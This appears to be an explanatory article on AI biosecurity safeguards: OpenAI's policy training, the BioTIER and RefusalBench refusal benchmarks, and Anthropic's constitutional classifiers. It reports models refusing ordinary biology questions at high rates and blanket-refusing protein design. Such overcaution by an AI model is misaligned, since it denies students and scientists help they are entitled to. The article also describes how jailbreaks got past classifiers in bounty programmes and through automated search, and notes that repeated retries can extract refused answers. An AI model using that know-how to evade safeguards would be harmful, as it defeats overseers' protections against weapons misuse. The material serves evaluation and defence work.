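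OpenAI's alternative is to teach the model the text of a written policy. It starts with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and trains it to be helpful using no safety data. OpenAI then adds the relevant part of the policy to each prompt, and the model generates reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

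OpenAI illustrates the result with a request that a user had encoded to hide its meaning. Its o1 model decoded the text, worked out which rule applied and declined. A word list would not have matched the encoded text. This is a single chosen example, but in general tests o1 also resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those tests don't isolate the effect of the policy training, because o1 reasons before it answers and the other models did not.

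*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model that training started from. This fits the formula above, in which the old answers become less likely but never disappear.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

OpenAI's earlier models mostly either answered in full or refused, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how fragile this is in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details twice, once in neutral language and once in language that sounded more suspicious. The model answered the neutral request in full and refused the other, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

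Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully and to give only general information when the details would be dangerous. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. It also declines if the user states a harmful aim, even when the information is general. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

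reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. With invented figures, a detailed but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a flat refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 1, close to the flat refusal's 1.1. Multiplication removes any reward for helpfulness once an answer is clearly unsafe, but still rewards a safe, helpful answer more than a refusal.

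Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 620 prompts related to biological risk. They compared two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. The two were about equally safe, but the version trained to give safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark.

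GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safe-completion training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method. In that comparison, unsafe answers also became milder, but not rarer. Safe completions therefore look like a clear improvement for legitimate users and a smaller one for security.

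*ALTSTEER* (2026) also moves away from bare refusals. It proposes a method that steers the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing the decision to refuse.

### Why rewording matters less, and chance matters more

A language model converts text into numbers that reflect what the words mean in context. Requests with similar meanings tend to produce similar numbers, so training the model to refuse one wording also makes it more likely to refuse others. A model trained to protect the bakery's recipe would therefore probably catch the honey sponge question, as a good classifier would. This doesn't always work, because in the o3 example two wordings of the same request led to opposite decisions.

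Trained refusals also involve chance, unlike pattern matching. A model normally picks each word or piece of a word at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. It can therefore refuse a request on one attempt and answer the same request on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes inconsistent refusals when only the temperature or the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) is changed.

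### The BioTIER test

A benchmark that measures refusals has to run each prompt several times and include harmless prompts as well as hazardous ones. SecureBio's BioTIER, published in July 2026, does both. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval in three rounds of review.

The prompts fall into three risk tiers. The highest contains 249 prompts on a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and SecureBio thinks a model should refuse them for almost everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research that vetted scientists, but not the general public, should be able to discuss. The remaining 144 are benign, although 60 come close to a risky subject. The refusal score combines the top two tiers, so "hazardous" below includes some questions that a virologist might ask for good reasons.

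Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026. They counted a refusal whenever the service reported blocking a request. Otherwise, they used votes from three small language models to decide whether the response contained the substance of what the user had asked for. A useful answer with a warning counted as an answer, while general information in place of the requested details counted as a refusal. A safe completion could therefore count as either an answer or a refusal.

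| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Refusal rates for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, while most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused very few prompts of either kind, so its high benign score is weak evidence that it can tell them apart. GPT-5's benign score is stronger evidence, because it also refused nearly three quarters of the hazardous prompts.

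Some differences in refusal rates reflect developers' decisions more than the difficulty of the task. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the hazardous prompts, which Marshall and colleagues attribute to the company's policy of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. The refusal rates of Google's Gemini models rose from about 9–12% in the 2.5 series to 45–54% in the 3 series.

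#### The cost to benign questions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score, but it also refused the most benign prompts, almost a quarter of them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* plays this down because most of the benign prompts that overcautious models refused were close to the risk boundary. That is true of Sonnet 4.6, which refused 23 of the 60 near-boundary prompts in at least seven runs out of ten. But it also refused 10 of the other 84, on ordinary subjects such as structural biology. Refusing about one in eight ordinary biology questions would be a serious nuisance to a student or scientist.

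Part of the explanation may be what Anthropic's models treat as risky. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions, as well as practical ones, more often than other developers' models did. If OpenAI is right that novices mostly lack hands-on skill, refusing conceptual questions should give less protection than refusing practical ones for each legitimate user it frustrates.

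#### A shared blind spot

The four models with the highest refusal scores were all Claude models, and a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that each wrongly answered. Marshall and colleagues withhold the theme's name for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in the theme, so the gap isn't specific to Anthropic's models.

Developers may all have left the subject out of their training examples, or they may consider it less dangerous than SecureBio's experts do. Either way, a second model or a filter built on the same view of what is hazardous would probably miss these prompts too.

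#### Open-weight models

No open-weight model refused even half of the hazardous prompts. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%, followed by GPT-oss 20B at 37.1% and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 at 33.4%. Trained refusals matter most for these models because their users can leave out any outer filter.

The low scores also limit what a strict service can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in at least four runs out of ten, and adding the other models raised the total only to 388. A person refused by one model can therefore often get some answer from another. How much this helps them depends on whether the answer is correct and usable, so a weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that answers a tenth of the time. BioTIER doesn't measure whether answers are correct or usable.

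### Scores that changed within weeks

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

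Each figure comes from nearly 4,000 runs, so chance can't explain changes of 12 to 28 points. The share of benign prompts answered stayed within about two points of its earlier level for all four models. Gemini's result is encouraging because it refused far more hazardous prompts with very little extra over-refusal. But these changes also left a ranking from May badly out of date by July, even though the models had kept the same names.

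#### Blocks by the service, refusals by the model

BioTIER's refusal score counts a block by the service's code the same as a refusal written by the model, so it measures the whole service rather than trained refusals alone.

In May, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals were blocks by the API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model, but in July almost 100% were. SecureBio concludes that Google had added or tightened a layer separate from the model, so the 28-point rise in refusals is not evidence that the model itself had become better at refusing.

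The May figure of 45.5% is a more direct measure of Gemini's trained refusals, since every refusal that month came from the model. It is close to GPT-oss 120B's 47.1%, and both are far below the figures for the best services. Neither figure shows how well training could work, because a developer that plans to add a filter has less reason to train the model to refuse. Tests that remove the outer checks from one model can better separate the effects of those checks from the effects of training.

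Outer filters may also explain much of the top BioTIER scores. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a separate set of 15 plainly hazardous biology prompts, five times each. The four Claude models refused every time, and every refusal came back as a block by the service. In the main part of the test, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests a few standard responses more than case-by-case reasoning by the model. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to Anthropic's "access path", meaning the model plus any filters the company puts around it.

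#### One model, two very different scores

The main part of *RefusalBench* uses 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set give the same task, but one uses a protein from an ordinary human source, one from a borderline pathogen and one from a source with recognised dual-use risk. Comparing them makes it easier to tell whether a service responds to the risk or refuses protein design in general.

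Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of these prompts, more than any other model, including 91.5% of the benign ones. In BioTIER, a few weeks later, it refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts. These results differ too much for either to be the model's general refusal rate. The two tests use different kinds of questions, and the researchers may have reached the model through hosts with different filters.

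GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results, including false positive rates, for each major way they offer a model, and update them as safeguards change. This is a modest request, and without such reporting a buyer can't know whether a published score applies to the service being sold.

Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.04. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, refusing 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt but also 76.6% of the benign ones, for a J of 0.23. The earlier Opus 4.6 also refused every dual-use prompt but refused benign ones less than half as often, so the newer version's extra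 strictness brought no benefit in this test.

J helps expose blanket refusal, but it gives both kinds of error equal weight. On the BioTIER figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 both have a J just over 0.7, although Sonnet refused 23 percentage points more of the hazardous prompts. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe could reasonably prefer Sonnet, and a university GPT-5.

The same study offers some evidence that Anthropic's service does more than match names. For benign human proteins, its models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A filter that checked only protein or organism names wouldn't produce this difference, though one that also checked for words such as "design" might. Weidener and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a keyword explanation because they didn't test reworded prompts.

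#### Tracking through November

SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, and refused about 99% of hazardous prompts both times. The model's J rose from about 0.36 to 0.56, but it still answered far fewer benign prompts than Sonnet 4.6, the most overcautious model in the original study.

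Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell instead, from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, while it continued to answer nearly all the benign ones. SecureBio traces both changes to API-level blocks. Most other models were steady over the same period. The largest recent changes in refusal scores therefore came from the code around the models, which a company can change without retraining the main model or renaming it.

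### Why an average is not a guarantee

A refusal rate of 96.4% is an average over many prompts and runs. The model might refuse each prompt 96.4% of the time, or it might always refuse most prompts and always answer a few, and these two cases call for different remedies.

If refusals vary at random, persistence pays. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 98% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one answer in 50 attempts is

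1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Account monitoring should notice somebody who sends the same hazardous request in 50 separate conversations, even though the model can't.

Sonnet 4.6's misses mostly clustered on particular requests rather than occurring at random. Its average miss rate of 3.6% is equivalent to about 14 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and it answered 14 prompts in at least four runs out of ten. If every prompt had the same 3.6% chance of an answer on each run, a prompt would hardly ever be answered that often. The high average refusal rate therefore offers little protection against someone who wants one of those 14 answers, and that person may not even need a second attempt.

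BioTIER also uses only single messages in English and includes no jailbreaks. A person who varies the wording or continues the conversation after a refusal could get past refusals more often than these figures suggest.

Seven of the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused the plainly hazardous prompts in all 75 runs. The 95% confidence interval for their refusal rate is 95.1% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate of almost one in twenty. That interval treats the 75 runs as independent, although they came from only 15 prompts. With one result per prompt, the lower limit falls to about 80%.

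## Anthropic's classifiers trained from written rules

Many of the refusals BioTIER counted came from code around the models, and companies say little about how that code determines what to block. Anthropic has described its system, Constitutional Classifiers, in some detail. People write the rules, as they do for a word list, but a classifier trained on examples of the rules checks each message.

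Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. They reason that a novice can't tell whether an answer is right and needs detailed help with most steps of a long process. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to a novice, but one that works on nearly all of them in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

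### From written rules to training examples

The written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describe in plain language what the model may and may not help with. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate training examples for its classifiers. The service never compares a message with the rules directly.

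Sharma and colleagues gave the constitution to a model without trained refusals, which wrote questions for every category and then answered them. Another model discarded answers that turned out to be refusals. The researchers then used models to translate the examples, reword them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks without changing their meaning. They also had a model generate new attacks, some several messages long, and added harmless questions from contractors.

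The bakery's owner could do the same with two rules, one allowing general baking advice and one forbidding the recipe for the house cake. If a new kind of request came up, the owner could edit a rule and retrain the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues found that including allowed categories alongside forbidden ones was essential for limiting over-refusal. The method still has the usual weakness of synthetic data, since a hazard that nobody thought to put in the constitution won't appear in the training examples.

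### Stopping an answer partway

The original system had two classifiers. One read the user's input before the model replied. The other read only the model's output and rescored it after every token, so the service could show text to the user immediately and still stop the reply partway.

The score after t tokens, p_t, estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The service stops the answer as soon as p_t exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

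loss = λ × L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p_t for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and λ sets its weight. Including L_text helps keep the classifier from overfitting to the examples.

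As training goes on, the team gradually replaces each token's score with the highest score so far. This matches the service, which stops an answer once the score crosses the threshold, even if the score would have fallen again later.

### The first system under attack

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders to report flaws). They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant got six answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, across all of that person's reports.

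This result is weaker than it sounds because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past. One report also seemed at first to show success on every question. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a bug in the service let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

The team also estimated how much the safeguards would slow down a long project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is

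0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The estimate assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but in the test only four reports got past the safeguards on the most resistant question, and more than 30 did on the easiest. An attacker might also manage some steps with a partial answer and a textbook. Sharma and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

They then compared the classifiers with trained refusals by running a random tenth of the participants' prompts against four versions of the system.

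| Version of the system | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without trained refusals | 16% |
| Model with trained refusals | 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Trained refusals stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the two classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. Even the model without refusals gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the hazardous details. The prompts came from people who were trying to get past safeguards, so the 14% doesn't show how the model handles plain requests. But a company most needs to stop the people who try to get past safeguards, and this 2024 model's refusals added very little protection against them.

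#### A version fit for use

A filter that refuses 44% of traffic is impractical for a business, so Anthropic trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It tested them on types of attack that were absent from the training examples. The guarded model refused over 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The attacks combined known jailbreaking techniques, and Anthropic kept only those that worked on a model without refusals, so the model's trained refusals alone were likely to stop few of them.

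The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which could be due to chance. It was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The refusal rate also depended on how much the constitution covered. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

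In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the method, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

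According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. They had two advantages over a real attacker. A program told them whenever an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as people found them. The challenge shows that people could break the system, and it is fairly good evidence that doing so took days of skilled work.

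The answers that got through were also less complete, containing on average over the eight questions about 70% as many of the expected details as an unguarded model's answers. Some of this gap probably arose because participants moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing answer.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 measures

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. They were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in the company's safety policy for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution, as it hadn't determined that Opus 4 was such a model.

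Anthropic intended the measures to prevent extended help with a weapons project, and universal jailbreaks in particular. They were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to keep the model from giving single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The constitution now had three categories instead of two, with a middle one for uses that may be legitimate but are also relevant to making a weapon.

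This aim fits Anthropic's view that an attacker would need help for weeks. The company accepts that its protection is weaker if a little guidance is enough.

Before release, Anthropic tested the classifiers on several sets of questions. The classifiers blocked every exchange from an internal trial on planning an attack, 64.6% of the WMDP questions and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in the last two sets, because both leave out the most dangerous material. A working virologist might well ask many of the questions in the virology test, so a high block rate there can reflect interference with legitimate research as well as protection against misuse.

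#### Finding and fixing jailbreaks

Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks, so it also planned to detect and fix them quickly. Slower, more powerful classifiers scan conversations after the answers have been sent, to detect new jailbreak techniques. A permanent bounty pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

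When somebody finds a jailbreak, Anthropic uses a language model to generate many variations of it and retrains the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

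The retraining also made the classifier block more harmless graduate-level biology questions (21.5%, up from 17.9%). Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this. Even the earlier rate suggests that a filter can refuse well under 1% of general traffic and still block nearly one in five questions from a biology student, because most general traffic is about other subjects.

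With these measures in place, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". That is up to 20% of the time, which would be alarming if an attacker could get everything they needed in one day. The forecast applies only while the classifiers are running. Anthropic would treat an outage that let harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak.

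Regular expressions appear in the safeguards report only once, as something Anthropic might add if jailbreaks became too common.

### Reading the answer with the question

The first system checked inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss a hazard apparent only from the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced its two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer in the context of the conversation as the model generates it. This increased the compute needed for the checks by about 50%, because a larger classifier had to process every answer.

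The team reduced the compute needed by running two classifiers in sequence. A small one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which made the decision. OpenAI's two-stage check is similar, but its first stage screens for a topic rather than for signs of harm.

#### Activation probes

Even a small classifier has to process the whole conversation again, although the main model has already done so. An activation probe avoids the repetition by using the numbers that the main model computes anyway. The version that Cunningham and colleagues used is about as simple as a classifier can be:

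p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of the model's activations at token t in all layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, this would take roughly 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

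A probe trained to score unfinished answers can get conflicting labels for the same text. For example, two answers may both begin "For a good honey sponge, start with", but one goes on to give general advice and the other reveals the recipe. Because the label applies to the whole answer, the shared opening is labelled harmless in one case and harmful in the other, and the probe learns to score it at about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by weighting each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability.

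Suppose the scores at three points in the recipe answer are −3, −1 and 4. The weights are 0.05, 0.37 and 54.6, so the last point gets about 99% of the weight and the harmless opening has little effect. In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalizes any token to which the probe gives a high harm score. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger the probe.

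On stored attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it is better suited to screening than to making the final decision. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with Haiku's. Its errors and Haiku's are still unlikely to be fully independent, because the probe learned from much the same examples as the other classifiers.

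In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

#### How much better the new system is

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version with eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. "Last generation" in the table is a rebuilt form of the 2025 design, with separate input and output classifiers.

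| System | Computing cost, relative | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system in the first paper. With so little extra compute needed, a company has little financial reason to leave the check out.

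The improvement in security is less certain. The final system's rate of high-risk jailbreaks is about a quarter of the last generation's, but it is based on one discovery in 198,000 attempts. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the last generation's rate of 0.019. The team also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. A classifier that reads both sides of a conversation is probably harder to fool, but these counts are too small to show how much harder.

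Anthropic reports in its blog post that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%. This figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase reported in the first paper, which covered a different set of rules and came from a sample too small to rule out chance. The final system refused about a third fewer harmless queries than the last-generation system in the table, but the two intermediate systems refused slightly fewer than the final one.

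Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that nobody in the bounty programme for the previous version found a jailbreak that gave full detail on every question, but experts outside the programme did find universal ones, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty turns up a universal jailbreak evidently depends on who takes part and what tools they have.

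### Machines that search for jailbreaks

An update of 19 October 2026 to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* makes the same point more strongly. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the April-to-September bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system matched the best human entry in one of the 24 pairs and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

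The 24 pairs are not independent tests, since a technique that works on one question may work on the next. The update also gives no absolute scores, so the winning entries could have been far short of a full answer. But the pattern is too consistent to be luck, and it makes the earlier results less reassuring. "No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours" describes what people could do by hand. Anthropic's figures of tens of hours of skilled work for a jailbreak may be far too high for an attacker with good automation.

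For now, such automation probably helps Anthropic more than its attackers. Anthropic can run its system against its own classifiers without limit and train on what it finds. An outsider who made thousands of attempts through ordinary accounts would repeatedly trigger the classifiers, which account monitoring should notice. This advantage will shrink as publicly available models get better at the same work. Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

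### The biology that Fable blocks

The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 cover far more biology than those on Opus 4 did. Anthropic sets them to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why, using cybersecurity as the example. A jailbreak often gets a request only slightly past a classifier's boundary. If the classifier also blocks harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, a user who gets slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. A universal jailbreak would defeat this "safety margin", but Anthropic believes most jailbreaks are narrower.

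The August 2026 retraining narrowed the margin for biology. After consulting internal and external experts, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. The restrictions are still broad. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers the newer Fable 5.2, says the classifiers catch a large fraction of dual-use queries, including those about drug design. It doesn't recommend Fable models for professional biology research.

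The checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so they can block a scientist's answer because of a sentence in a paper that the model looked up. If the scientist then switches back to Fable in the same conversation, the original request may set off the classifier again. To make large-scale attacks more expensive, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the answer begins, including scientists' requests that it blocks by mistake.

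The classifiers also affect people outside biology. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, the model's filters can react to encoded data, very complicated instructions and commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that programmers use to identify saved versions of their code. A classifier trained on disguised requests will sometimes misclassify ordinary technical text as a disguised request.

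#### Access for vetted users

Since the blocking happens in code, Anthropic can switch it off for particular customers without retraining the model. Under the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic could exempt an organisation from certain classifiers after checking that it was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor the organisation's use and kept the right to turn the classifiers back on. Anyone who steals an exempt customer's access key also gets the exemption, so Anthropic watches for leaked keys.

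Fable now has a counterpart for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, and biologists can apply for Mythos through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. A trained refusal could hardly separate vetted users from others as reliably, because a model can't verify a user's claims about their job.

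Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to the weaker Opus models in late August 2026, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. A scheme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos had only just enrolled its first participants. OpenAI has had the same difficulty, and acknowledged in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". That program was for selected institutions that already had contracts with the company.

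#### Whether the protection is worth the blocked work

For the narrow classifiers, the trade-off looks good. The final system of January 2026 refused about one request in 2,000 and required about 1% more computing. An attacker could no longer get weapons advice with a jailbreak copied from the internet, and had to find a new one and use it before Anthropic found it and retrained the classifier. Automation has made finding new jailbreaks faster, but it is still much harder than copying one.

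The case for Fable's wider block is harder to judge. A blocked request usually goes to Opus 5, so most scientists still get help, but from a weaker model. The loss is also small for science in general. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. But the loss falls almost entirely on people who work with pathogens, toxins and drugs, some of whom are developing defences against the same threats. Anthropic hasn't published how many professional requests it blocks or how many dangerous answers the safety margin has prevented. Without those figures, the strongest argument for such a wide block is that legitimate scientists can apply to bypass it. The strength of that argument depends on how quickly Anthropic approves applications and how many it accepts.

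## Models running without their outer filters

Anthropic can switch its classifiers off for a vetted customer, which leaves only the model's own training to stop a hazardous answer. It is hard to tell from a live service how well that training would work alone, because the outer filter usually acts first. Models that ran with the filter off provide better evidence. OpenAI gives outside testers access to such models before a release, and Anthropic mistakenly left its classifiers off for thousands of contractors. Open-weight models never have a guaranteed outer filter, because whoever runs them chooses the surrounding code.

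### One model under several settings

In October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of the model with different safeguards. Some had the full set OpenAI uses in production. Others had the biology classifiers switched off but kept their trained refusals. A "railfree" variant, which OpenAI has not released, had neither.

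One of SecureBio's benchmarks asks for help with getting past the screening of DNA orders. It separates the variants sharply.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology classifiers | Trained refusals | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three production configurations | On | Yes | 100% |
| Early variant | Off | Yes | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | Off | Yes | 100% |
| Railfree | Off | No | 0% |

Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this benchmark with their classifiers off. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused barely more often than the railfree variant. Some of its answers were partly cautious, but SecureBio warns that the help they gave could still carry over to harmful uses.

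SecureBio gained access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused everything, probably among the updated configurations that arrived on 6 November. The loss and the repair both happened before the public release on 17 November.

Even if OpenAI had released the early variant, its classifiers would have blocked these requests. That is reassuring about the service, but it also means the model could lose its refusals unnoticed. A tester with ordinary access would have recorded a 100% refusal rate before the model's refusals disappeared, while they were missing and after they came back. In the production configurations, every refusal was a block by the service's code, so the rate doesn't measure the model's own behavior.

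The 100% from the updated variant is weaker evidence than the 100% from earlier models. By then OpenAI knew which requests the model had failed to refuse, and training aimed at a known failure can fix it without restoring caution more generally. A new set of prompts on related subjects would be a better test. The 2.1% comes from a single narrow task, and the early variant may have refused other hazardous biology requests as usual. The result does show that a model can go from refusing every request of one kind to refusing almost none between versions.

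SecureBio has also switched the filters off in earlier tests, mainly to measure what the models could do. In April 2026 SecureBio (2026) tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filter disabled, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that this lets testers probe a model's abilities more deeply. With the filter off, they can see answers that it would have blocked. They can also see when the model itself refuses, and SecureBio was able to compare GPT-6.2 Astra's results with those from the earlier models.

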